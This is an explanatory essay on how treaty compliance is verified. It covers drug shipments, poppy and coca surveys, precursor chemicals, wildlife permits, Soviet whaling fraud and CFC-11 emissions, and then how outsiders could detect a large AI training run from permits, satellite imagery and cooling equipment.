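Nobody can tell by inspecting a crate of morphine whether its owner is allowed to ship it. The drug treaties deal with this by having two governments keep separate records of the same shipment. If a company in country A orders 20 kg of morphine from a manufacturer in country B, both countries' governments record the shipment.

1. A's government has already told the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of independent experts that monitors the drug treaties, that the country needs 60 kg this year.
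2. A's drug authority gives the company an import authorization for 20 kg.
3. B's authority checks that document and A's remaining estimate, issues an export authorization, and sends A a copy.
4. When the crate arrives, A's authority writes the quantity received on the export authorization and returns it to B.

If only 18 kg arrive, the returned document won't match B's record, and both governments will know that 2 kg went missing in transit. If somebody forged the import authorization, A will have no record of issuing it. If A's importers had already ordered 45 kg, the new order would bring the total to 65 kg, and B should refuse it. So a cheat must fool or bribe officials in two countries. According to UN Ukraine, the estimates work because they apply to every state, including those that never joined the treaties.

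A wildlife match works much the same way. The green python is a tree snake from New Guinea and northern Australia that sells well as a pet, and CITES allows trade in it with an export permit. Suppose Indonesia issues a permit for 100 live green pythons. The permit names the species, the number of animals, the exporter and the importer, and it includes a code for the animals' source, such as W for wild-caught or C for captive-bred. Customs officers at the port of departure record how many snakes leave. If officers at the port of arrival count 130, the permit doesn't cover 30 of them. If they doubt that the permit is genuine, they can ask Indonesia whether it issued one with that permit number.

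Both countries also report their yearly trade to CITES, so anyone can compare the totals. But this check comes late, and many of the differences have innocent explanations. For example, some exporting countries report the permits they issued rather than the animals they shipped.

INCB considers the drug system a success. It reports that very little legally produced narcotic material now leaks into illegal markets, and that leakage of psychotropic substances (mostly sedatives and stimulants, which a 1971 treaty covers) has virtually stopped (UN News, 2026). INCB helps to run the system it is assessing, but the claim is plausible because traffickers can instead grow or make their own drugs and ship them without papers, or with papers for other goods. A document check exposes a false or missing permit only when somebody looks at the goods, so it reveals little about production that never enters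 the legal channel.

### Counting poppy and coca from space

Some of that production is easy to see. Opium poppy, the raw material of heroin, stands in fields for months, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) surveys it by satellite. *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) describes the method. Analysts use false-colour images in which healthy plants appear bright pink. Wheat and other crops can look the same, but farmers usually harvest poppy earlier, so the analysts compare images from two dates.

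Poppy surveys also need people on the ground to check the images. In northern Kandahar, UN teams visited fields that looked like poppy from above and found that many contained cumin, which the UN had encouraged farmers to plant. In central Badakhshan, the images at first showed little poppy because many of the plants had failed for lack of water, but field reports described at least as much poppy as the year before.

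Multiplying the cultivated area by an estimated yield gives potential production. In 2025, 10,200 hectares at 29 kg per hectare gave a potential 296 tonnes of opium. The Taliban banned the crop in April 2022 and had cut cultivation by about 95% by 2025.

| Year | Poppy in Afghanistan (hectares) | Potential opium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 |
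| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 |
| 2026 | 43,300 | about 1,500 |

The 2026 figure shows the first large increase since the ban, according to Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026). It is also less certain than earlier figures. Systematic measurement on the ground was impossible, so UNODC relied on satellite images and agricultural projections, as ABC Color's *Afganistán multiplica por cinco la producción de opio pese al veto* (2026) reports. Farmers had also learned to hide poppy in small plots among cereals or inside walled compounds, and they staggered sowing and harvesting, which undermines a method that recognizes poppy by its early harvest.

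The Taliban and UNODC disagree about the area of a crop that grows in the open. The Taliban say the true area is about half UNODC's estimate, because UNODC failed to subtract 22,000 hectares that the Taliban destroyed. UNODC says its estimate already accounts for the destruction, though it could not verify the 22,000 figure.

UNODC has sometimes published an error range. For 2018 it gave 242,000 to 283,000 hectares around a central estimate of 263,000, or about 8% either way. Such a range covers the error from photographing only a sample of the farmland. It doesn't include the error from fields that analysts misread or miss, which probably matters more now that farmers hide their plots. The headline area for 2025 has no range.

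Colombia shows that a fairly good measurement of crop area can still produce a poor estimate of drug production. Colombia grows more coca, the plant used to make cocaine, than any other country. UNODC's *Colombia potential cocaine production increased by 53 per cent in 2023* put the crop at 253,000 hectares, up 10%, and potential cocaine production at 2,664 tonnes, up 53%. For both percentages to be right, production per hectare must have risen by 39% in one year (1.53/1.10 = 1.39). President Gustavo Petro objected that UNODC divides the country into four regions and extrapolates from a survey of just one, according to Latin America Reports' *Petro proposes end to UN cocaine monitoring in Colombia, citing inaccuracies*.

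Indepaz (2026), a Colombian research institute that sides with Petro's government, reports that UNODC has since admitted flaws in the method and that the rise in yields began years earlier. That would make sense if surveyors returned to a region after several years and assigned all the change since their last visit to the latest year. The survey for 2024 came out in mid-2026, after months of negotiation. It gave an area of 261,000 hectares but no production estimate, which UNODC will not publish until it has revised the method. The 53% figure had already done political damage, because Washington cited it when it "decertified" Colombia, that is, formally found that the country was failing to fight drugs.

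Sources differ even on the area planted with coca in Colombia. The Colombian police, who photograph the fields from aircraft, reported a fall of 56.9% in the three years to August 2025, while UNODC's estimates rose in 2023 and 2024. For 2020, the White House drug policy office estimated 245,000 hectares and UNODC estimated 143,000.

The surveys also come too late to stop a harvest. In northern Afghanistan the season ends in July, but UNODC did not publish its 2026 results until 29 October. The surveys inform policy, while officials on the ground find and destroy particular fields.

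The Afghan figures can be used to roughly test the deterrence condition from the first section. In 2025 a hectare of poppy in Badakhshan brought in about $12,000 and a hectare of wheat about $800, so the gain from cheating, G, was $11,200 (ignoring the farmer's costs). If officials destroy the crop and do nothing else, the farmer loses the $800 that wheat would have earned, so the threshold is 11,200/12,000, or 93%. That year the Taliban reported destroying just over 4,000 hectares, most of it before the satellite images were taken. Counting those fields, farmers had planted nearly 14,000 hectares and lost about 30% of them.

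By that calculation almost every farmer should have planted poppy, but most did not. They presumably feared something worse than losing a crop, such as prison or violence. It helped the Taliban that poppy was easy to detect, but much of the deterrence must have come from a heavy penalty.

### From fields to laboratories

Synthetic drugs can be made without growing a crop. The 296 tonnes of opium from 2025 would make 22 to 34 tonnes of export-quality heroin, so each kilogram of heroin takes 0.3 to 0.5 hectares of poppy. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is roughly 50 times as strong as heroin, so one kilogram can replace the heroin from at least 15 hectares of poppy. A chemist can make it from industrial chemicals in a rented building that, like a small training site, may look ordinary from outside.

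UNODC knows much less about such drugs. Its opium survey reports poppy cultivation by province, but for Afghan methamphetamine it has mostly prices and seizures. A kilogram cost between $600 and $850 when regular monitoring began in late 2022, and the price fell below $600 from late 2024 while seizures in the region rose. Together these suggest a growing supply, but UNODC could not establish whether Afghan laboratories were making more or the drug was coming in from other countries.

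Governments responded to hidden laboratories by monitoring precursors, the chemicals from which people make drugs. A third treaty, the 1988 convention against drug trafficking, brought precursors under international control (INCB, 2026). INCB runs an online system in which the exporting government announces a shipment of a listed precursor before it leaves. The importing government can then check whether the buyer exists and has a believable use for the chemical, and can object if not. This is the morphine check done before shipment, so governments can stop the goods if there is a mismatch, before anyone can use them. More than 190 countries and territories took part in 2025 and monitored over 34,000 planned shipments, according to UN News. In one case, the advance notice stopped three tons of a fentanyl precursor.

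The weakness of these controls is that they cover only listed chemicals. A manufacturer who cannot buy a listed chemical may be able to buy the one it is made from, or a "designer precursor", a close relative of the listed chemical developed to get around the controls. Such a shipment can pass through customs under its true name with honest documents. Officers see the goods, the sender and the recipient, but the shipment needs no permit. In the terms of the first section, detection and attribution succeed but identification fails.

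Regulators have been adding to the list ever since. Governments put two fentanyl precursors under international control in 2017, three more in 2022 and another two in 2024. INCB (2025) reports that the 2024 additions also included 16 precursors of amphetamine-type drugs. The European Union has added nine other chemicals, eight of them used to make synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulants. The EU's drugs agency assessed the nine in 2025 (EUDA, 2026), and the controls took effect on 18 September 2026. Manufacturers can switch to a new substitute before regulators list it.

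INCB has therefore tried to anticipate the substitutions by giving governments a list of chemicals that could replace those already under control. It also keeps a surveillance list of unlisted chemicals that drug makers are known to use, with definitions broad enough to include common derivatives. INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted* describes two further tools, one for voluntary notices about shipments of unlisted chemicals and one that police and customs use to share information about incidents. These measures all depend on cooperation because the treaty's trade controls do not apply to unlisted chemicals. Governments could control more substitutes by listing whole families of chemicals, but then many more legitimate buyers of ordinary chemicals would need permission.

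Recent reports do not suggest that precursor control has contained illicit drug manufacturers. INCB's *Technical report on illicit drug manufacturing equipment* (2025) finds that illicit laboratories have become notably larger and more sophisticated, which suggests that fear of discovery is not keeping some of them small. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* warns that the shortage of Afghan heroin could push traffickers and users towards synthetic opioids, according to Amu TV (2026). If that happens, the campaign against opium poppy, which satellites can monitor, will have encouraged a shift to drugs whose production they cannot monitor.

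### Wild animals with captive-bred papers

Wildlife traders can get a genuine permit with a false source code, which records a wild-caught animal as captive-bred. This is easier than developing new chemistry. CITES and many national laws treat captive-bred animals more leniently because breeding them need not reduce the wild population. To count as captive-bred, an animal must be born on a farm to parents that the farm acquired legally. The farm must also have bred a second generation, or show that it can.

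Indonesia protects its wild green pythons but lets farms export captive-bred ones. Jessica Lyons and Daniel Natusch surveyed wildlife traders in eastern Indonesia between 2009 and 2011 and followed the snakes to breeding farms that exported them. They estimated that at least 80% of the green pythons exported as captive-bred came from the wild.

These snakes would pass the document check described earlier. The box contains 100 green pythons, as the permit says it should, and Indonesia confirms that it issued the permit. Officers can inspect the whole shipment and still not know where the animals were born. This is again a failure of identification, and more border inspections would not fix it.

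Arithmetic can sometimes show that a farm is selling wild-caught animals as captive-bred. Suppose a snake farm has 50 breeding females, each lays 15 eggs a year, and 60% of the young survive to sale. The farm can sell 450 snakes a year, so if it exports 2,000, at least 1,550 came from somewhere else. TRAFFIC, an organization that monitors the wildlife trade, made this kind of comparison for Tokay geckos in 2015. Indonesia had approved exports of about 3 million captive-bred geckos a year, and TRAFFIC concluded that the breeders could not plausibly produce that many. The method works only with an honest count of the breeding animals, and it can't catch a farm that mixes in only a few wild ones.

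DNA tests can check a farm's claim that it bred a particular animal. An animal inherits one copy of each stretch of DNA from its mother and one from its father, so a young snake whose copies do not fit the supposed parents is not their offspring. If an unrelated snake has a 60% chance of fitting by luck at any one stretch, its chance of fitting at ten independent stretches is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the tester needs samples from the parents, and the farm may say they have died. A match also does not show whether the parents were poached.

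Isotope tests give evidence of what an animal ate. Carbon has a common light form and a rarer heavy one, and maize contains relatively more of the heavy form than most forest plants do. Animals pass the difference up the food chain. Laboratories express it as

δ¹³C = (R_sample / R_standard − 1) × 1000

where R is the ratio of heavy to light carbon. Suppose snakes raised on grain-fed mice measure −16 and wild ones −26. A snake that measures −24 got about a fifth of its carbon from farm food, which makes a birth on the farm unlikely. But a dealer who keeps a wild snake for long enough will shift its value towards −16 as it grows new tissue. Real populations also overlap, so the test works better for some species and places than others.

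Both kinds of test have been more useful for ivory. Scientists can compare a tusk's DNA with samples of elephant dung from across Africa to estimate where the elephant lived, and measure radioactive carbon in the tusk to estimate when it died. The results can disprove a trader's claim that ivory comes from an old stockpile. The tests are too slow and expensive to use on every shipment, so they mainly help with shipments an officer already suspects.

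### What seizures prove

UNODC has long said that less than 2% of the world's sea containers are inspected. The figure covers all kinds of cargo and is best read as a rule of thumb. If inspections were random, a smuggler with one container would face a risk of at most 2%, and the deterrence condition would require a penalty at least 49 times as large as the gain. But customs officers pick containers by route, sender, declared weight and tips, so the real risk could be higher for a careless smuggler and lower for a careful one.

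Seizure records are therefore a poor guide to the whole trade. UNODC's 2024 wildlife crime report counted seizures in 162 countries and territories between 2015 and 2021, affecting about 4,000 species. These records show which species people smuggle, and by what routes and methods, and they give a minimum for the amount smuggled. But they also depend on where officers look and which governments report, so a port that doubles its inspections may appear to have a growing smuggling problem.

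The quantity seized, S, is the total trade, T, multiplied by the share that officers intercept, r:

S = r × T

Colombia's cocaine seizures rose by 19% in 2024, according to Indepaz. The increase could reflect 19% more cocaine, better policing, or a mixture of the two. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an independent estimate of T, which UNODC withheld for that year.

Prices help a little in interpreting seizures. If police were catching more of a constant supply, the drug should become scarcer and more expensive, so rising seizures with falling prices (as with Afghan methamphetamine) point to a growing T. Stockpiles complicate this reasoning. KabulNow (2026) reports UNODC's estimate that Afghan opium stocks could last until the end of 2026, so opiates seized during the ban may come largely from opium produced before it.

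Estimates of both S and T exist for cocaine, but the ratio between them can be misleading. UNODC's *Monitoring of Territories with Presence of Coca Crops* reports global seizures of 2,026 tonnes and estimated production of 2,757 tonnes in 2022. These figures give an interception rate of 73%, but the production figure is for pure cocaine, while the seizures include whatever dealers mixed in. If the seized cocaine averaged 80% purity, the rate would be 59%, and at 50% purity it would be 37%.

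The production figure is doubtful too. If Colombian yields had already reached their 2023 level in 2022, which is possible on Indepaz's account, Colombia produced about 680 tonnes more that year than UNODC estimated. At 80% purity, the interception rate would then fall from 59% to 47%, even though the amount of cocaine seized is unchanged.

A better estimate of T requires data other than seizures. For rhino horn, rangers can count carcasses. For cocaine, chemists can measure traces in city sewage and estimate how much people used. Customs could also open some containers at random. Suppose a port handles a million containers a year and its officers, following their suspicions, find illegal wildlife in 100. A random check of 1,000 others finds it in two. That suggests about 2,000 such containers in all and a detection rate of 5%. But with only two finds, the 95% confidence interval runs from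 about 240 containers to 7,200, so the detection rate could be anywhere between 1% and 41%.

Seizures of smuggled goods, including AI chips, show that officers sometimes intercept them. But a hundred seizures could be most of what is smuggled or almost none of it, so working out the share intercepted requires an independent estimate of the total.

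## Hidden violations in Soviet whaling and CFC-11 production

Whaling regulators also lacked an independent estimate of the total catch. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which administers a 1946 convention signed by 15 nations, limited how many whales its members' fleets could kill. But it relied on the fleets' own counts, and from 1948 the Soviet Union submitted false figures. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, relies on national reports too. It banned production of the gas CFC-11 from 2010, but production had apparently resumed within a few years. The whaling fraud became public after about 46 years, and the CFC-11 violation after five or six.

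### How the fleets reported their catches

Whalers had to respect catch limits, seasons, closed areas and minimum lengths, and leave some species alone. Each fleet reported the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales it caught to a central statistics bureau. Factory ships cut up the whales at sea, so there was little left to check in port, and no independent inspectors sailed with them until 1972. *Too Much Is Never Enough*, by Ivashchenko and Clapham, explains that governments could report their own fleets' infractions but had no procedure for reporting anyone else's.

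In the Antarctic, one catch limit covered several species. The IWC measured it in blue whale units, where one unit was 1 blue whale, 2 fin whales, 2.5 humpbacks or 6 sei whales. If a fleet killed 1,000 humpbacks but reported only 100, its catch would count as 40 units instead of 400.

The Soviet fleets did this on a huge scale. Ivashchenko and Clapham set the official returns beside the best estimates of the true catch:

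| Soviet catch | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species, Antarctic | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| All species, North Pacific | 169,615 | 194,177 |

The two totals differ from the reported ones by 177,130 whales. The same paper's summary gives 178,726, and *What's the catch?*, a study of Japanese whaling data, gives 178,811, so "about 180,000" is a fair round figure. But it is a net figure, because the fleets also reported killing about 13,000 more fin, sei and other whales than they had, perhaps to account for the products they had made. About 190,000 whales were therefore missing from the returns.

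The fleets also lied about the whales they did report. In the North Pacific they killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and recorded many of them as males. These false records led other IWC members to conclude that whalers were taking too many males. The IWC members then lowered the minimum length from 11.6 m to 9.2 m to shift the hunt towards females, which made the problem worse because females were already severely depleted.

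Soviet whaling crews had strong reasons to cheat. Those who met the state's production target earned a bonus of 25% to 60% of their salary, and planners often set the next year's target at whatever the fleet had just achieved. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets, but Moscow told them to help meet the target. The inspectors reported that one North Pacific fleet killed 6,006 whales in 1966, 4,391 of them in violation of the rules.

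A secret Soviet report from the early 1960s put the illegal share of the Antarctic catch at 60% and predicted that humpbacks would disappear from the catch completely if international inspectors came aboard. This is unusually direct support for step 1 of the argument, that a licence binds only if others are likely to notice a breach. The writers worked with the fleets that were breaking the rules and expected them to stop once foreigners were watching.

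### What other governments suspected

Other whaling nations noticed many signs of Soviet violations. Soviet ships hunted out of season, and the Soviet Union increased its Antarctic fleets from two to four while promising to take only 20% of the total catch. In the early 1960s, humpback populations off eastern Australia and Oceania collapsed so fast that whaling stations on shore had to close. The Soviets also returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, and said the tags came from a sperm whale and a fin whale.

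The IWC's advisers saw that something was wrong with the Soviet data. Other nations' catch per unit of effort fell steadily as whales became scarce, while the Soviet figures varied erratically, so the advisers left most of the Soviet data out of their analysis. But nobody seems to have guessed the scale of the cheating, and no government formally raised it. Norway's whalers and officials discussed the matter privately in 1960 but kept quiet because they feared that the Soviet Union would pull out of any agreement. An accusation would have achieved little anyway, because the convention left punishment to the whalers' own government. The Soviet government had ordered the cheating, so the penalty, L, was roughly zero.

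Some of those who might have accused the Soviet Union of cheating were cheating too. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared Japan's reported sperm whale lengths with true Soviet records from the same ocean. Before 1972, one Soviet fleet killed 5,536 females, of which 153 were long enough to be legal. Japan reported 5,799 females, 5,686 of them supposedly legal, and put 88.5% of the lengths between 11.6 m and 12.0 m, just above the limit. Real whale lengths do not cluster like that. This kind of test can show that a return is false, but it cannot recover the true figure, and here it needed honest Soviet data that came to light decades later.

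### Observers, and the people who kept the records

Norway proposed international observers in 1954. The Soviet Union and others delayed them for 17 years by arguing over national quotas, coverage of shore stations and whose citizens could serve. When the scheme started in 1972, large-scale unrestricted catches stopped, although whales were also scarcer by then.

Some cheating continued under the observer scheme. Soviet and Japanese fleets carried each other's observers while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. At least some of the Japanese observers knew about illegal catches and went along with them, while others missed them. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how crews who had caught a forbidden whale radioed the factory ship, where colleagues distracted the observer for the half hour it took to cut the animal up.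 The Soviets killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year.

Insiders revealed the full story after the Soviet Union broke up. Alexei Yablokov, a Russian biologist, told it to a conference of 1,500 scientists and published an account in 1994. The editors of Berzin's memoir *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* call the speech a national confession. Some Soviet biologists had kept secret documents from the whaling years, which made it possible to correct most of the false data, according to *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016).

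The whaling violations became known too late to protect some whale populations. In the North Pacific, Soviet whalers killed 681 right whales and reported 11. A recent estimate puts the eastern population there at 30 animals.

### Measuring a banned gas from a distance

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere, it releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Governments reported almost no production after 2006, but old foam and refrigeration equipment still held well over a million tonnes. This stock leaked slowly, so some emissions were expected and legal.

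Scientists can work out global emissions without asking any government or factory. They measure the concentration of the gas at remote sites, calculate how much the atmosphere holds, and apply a balance:

E = B/τ + ΔB

Here E is the amount emitted in a year, B is the amount in the atmosphere, τ is the average time before sunlight and chemical reactions destroy the gas, and ΔB is the year's change in B, which is negative when B falls. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and τ is 50 years, so 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 50,000 tonnes. If the fall slows to 40,000, emissions have risen to 60,000. An error in τ affects the estimated level of emissions much more than the estimated increase. With a τ of 60 years, the two estimates drop to about 33,000 and 43,000, but the increase is still 10,000.

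In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that the decline in the gas's atmospheric concentration slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions rose from 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes in 2002–2012 to 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or 25 ± 13%.

A change in atmospheric circulation could also slow the decline, so the team looked for other signs of new emissions. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, as it would if someone in the north were emitting more. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air that was rich in CFC-11 had also begun to contain more of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia, a correlation that had not been strong before 2012. Computer models suggested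 that circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. Leaks from old foam seemed an unlikely cause, because the leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making the gas without reporting it.

The paper appeared in May 2018. The team had discussed the slowdown at conferences since 2016, when it was still unsure whether emissions or circulation was responsible, so part of the delay went into ruling out innocent explanations. The use of the gas also caused some delay, because most of the new CFC-11 probably went into foam, which traps it and releases it over many years.

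### Finding the source, and the regions nobody can see

Global measurements could not identify the country responsible for the rise in CFC-11 emissions. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two stations much closer to the likely source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. These stations measure the air many times a day, and the concentration rises when the wind blows from a place emitting the gas. The team used weather models to calculate which map of emissions best fitted the measurements. Eastern China's emissions were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

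The measurements traced the emissions to provinces, but investigators on the ground had to identify the industry. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against environmental crime, investigated in China straight after the 2018 paper and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam manufacturers, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Chinese inspectors then closed some illegal plants, though the production they uncovered was small compared with the emissions.

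Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes, about the same as in 2008–2012. Eastern China's emissions in 2019 were 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes, 10,000 ± 3,000 below their 2014–2017 level. Emissions of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China was already declining during 2017 and 2018, so the 2018 paper may not account for the whole drop. Publicity and enforcement probably caused much of it, but did not necessarily start it.

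The exact amount of unreported CFC-11 production is unknown. Estimates for 2013 to 2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, and foam around the world may now hold an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes that has yet to leak. Even so, damage to the ozone layer should be limited if emissions stay down.

The source of the rest of the global increase is also unknown, partly because so few stations are in the right places. A station should ideally be within about 1,000 to 2,000 km of the region it monitors, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the atmospheric regional monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol*. The Gosan and Hateruma stations happened to be downwind of China's illegal producers. NRDC's *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* (2025) notes that most of Africa has no such coverage. The treaty's members set aside $400,000 to evaluate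 possible sites, and in 2025 they moved ahead with pilot projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*.

### Why the gas was easier to catch

The whaling and ozone treaties both relied on self-reports that turned out to be wrong. Unlike the whaling, CFC-11 production left evidence that the producers could not suppress, because the escaped gas mixed into air that scientists in other countries were already sampling. Two separate networks could check each other's results, so nobody had to rely on rumours or a rival's claims.

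Whaling left independent traces too, in the collapsing humpback populations and the misreported tags. But a shortage of whales has several possible causes, including decades of legal overhunting, and it does not show who killed them. The trace of CFC-11 was easier to interpret because almost no new production was legal. Once scientists had ruled out leaks from old foam and changes in atmospheric circulation, any increase suggested illegal production.

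A licensing system for AI would lack that advantage. Some large training runs would be legal, so evidence of a run would not by itself be evidence of a violation.

### What trace a training run might leave

The nearest thing to escaping gas would be the model itself. If a company releases a model that its licensed training cannot explain, outsiders have grounds for suspicion. With luck they can also estimate the size of the run. For a standard design,

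C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, it was trained on. A model with 10¹² parameters would cross the usual threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens. If the company publishes the model's files, anyone can count N, but D remains a guess. If it offers the model only through a website, outsiders can see neither. Developers often make statements about their training, but these are self-reports.

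Outsiders could instead try to infer a model's training compute from its abilities, but training methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 10²⁵ two years later, well below the threshold. A surprisingly capable model could therefore come from an illegal run or from a more efficient legal one. A developer might also have trained it on a stronger model's answers, which takes much less compute. Atmospheric scientists similarly had to distinguish new CFC-11 emissions from changes in atmospheric circulation, but they had decades of measurements of several gases to help them.

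This trace would also appear only after the training run has finished. Late detection mattered less for CFC-11 because the damage depends on the total amount of gas released, so stopping production still prevented most of the possible harm.

Evidence of an unlicensed training run might also never reach outsiders. Foam made with CFC-11 leaks the gas whether or not its owner wants it to, but a developer can keep a model in-house indefinitely and use it to write software or plan cyberattacks. Outsiders might notice that the company or state was doing unusually well, but that has many possible explanations.

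Insiders are the remaining source of evidence. The Soviet case suggests that they may be slow to speak. Whole crews knew about the illegal catches, as did inspectors, scientists and ministry officials, but revealing the documents was a crime. Insiders who do speak, however, could have strong proof. The Soviet fleets kept accurate secret records because managers needed to know how many whales they had really caught, and a developer conducting an unlicensed training run would need accurate records for the same reason. An employee who copied the computer logs could show how many chips the run used and for how long, perhaps while it was still going on.

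## A large training run seen from outside

Outsiders with no informant inside the company can start by examining the data center. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, the chips need electricity, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that the operator must remove. The first signs of a run appear more than a year before anyone switches on a chip.

### From cleared land to waste heat

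Paperwork is often the earliest sign. In the United States, a developer has to apply to local authorities for building, water and air quality permits, and many authorities publish the applications online. The air permit is especially informative, because data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts and the exhaust pollutes the air. According to *Methodology*, in which the non-profit research institute Epoch AI explains how it tracks data centers, an air permit gives at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. Applications that cover gas turbines often also include blueprints and the owner's name, though many places publish less.

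The developer then clears the land, which is visible in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. These images are too coarse to show a car but clear enough to show a field turning into bare earth. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that belong to Oracle, clearing for the first two buildings began around 31 May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The first building was fully operational about 16 months later.

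Most large sites connect to the grid through a substation, which in the United States is usually an open yard of transformers and cables. Developers who want more power, or want it sooner, also burn gas on site. Cleanview, which tracks such projects, found in permit documents that Abilene's gas turbines have an initial capacity of 360 MW, and determined from satellite images that they took 13 months to build.

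The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, but photographs from an aircraft showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and an image from that October showed 12. Outsiders detected the permit violation, identified it and knew who was responsible. It helped that the permit limited the number of large outdoor objects, which can be counted from the air.

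Construction follows a fairly regular order of foundations, steel frame, roof, walls and cooling equipment, so images can contradict a company's announcements. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna said that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Images taken before the roof goes on can also show where the rows of computer racks will stand, but after that, images from an ordinary camera can show only the outside.

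An infrared camera can help show whether the finished building is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because their chips run and need cooling around the clock. SatVu, a British company, sells thermal satellite images with 3.5 m pixels. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that SatVu's image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, distinguishes active chillers and transformers from dormant ones. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that a site's heat signature shifts with its workload. That is plausible for the amount of work but not the kind, because a Bitcoin mine and an AI cluster that draw the same power give off the same heat.

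Data centers in reused buildings lack some of the earlier signs. The Helios data center was once a Bitcoin mine, so it already had structures and a power connection, which left fewer changes for satellites to detect. SynMax's *Drone imagery confirms Helios 1 DC01 operational* reports that a drone's thermal camera showed the first hall running on 31 July 2026, when another tracking service still listed its start date as 30 November.

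A training run's power draw appears on the utility's meters, which outsiders can read only if the utility cooperates. Even then, a large load could belong to many kinds of customer. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, and between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed that, though this count is probably too low.

### How Epoch AI counts chips from orbit

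Epoch AI's researchers often have little direct information about a site's power, so they infer it from the cooling equipment, as one of them told 404 Media in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. If the chips can draw 100 MW, the cooling equipment outside must be able to remove at least 100 MW of heat.

1. The researchers identify the type of cooling. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans on top, while cooling towers have a few very large fans.
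2. They estimate the capacity of one unit from its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. For this they use a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. They multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead", because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lights. This gives the IT power, the most that the computing equipment can draw.
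4. They multiply the IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or usually by 1.4 for others, to get the power of the whole facility, including its cooling.
5. They divide the IT power by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of the server and other equipment.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. With an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1, the IT power is 210.5/1.1, or 191 MW, and the whole building can draw about 230 MW.

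The last step also requires the type of chip. If no document gives it, the researchers infer it from what the owner was buying shortly before the site opened. Each building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power and uses recent Nvidia chips. A B200 draws about 1.2 kW, and Epoch AI multiplies by 1.74 to cover everything around it, so

103,000 kW / (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 49,000 chips

This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 B200s for the first building. One B200 equals about 2.5 H100s, so the building holds roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents.

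Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 MW usually means the true value is between 71 and 140 MW. Its cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, but the researchers had tuned the model on those same figures. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

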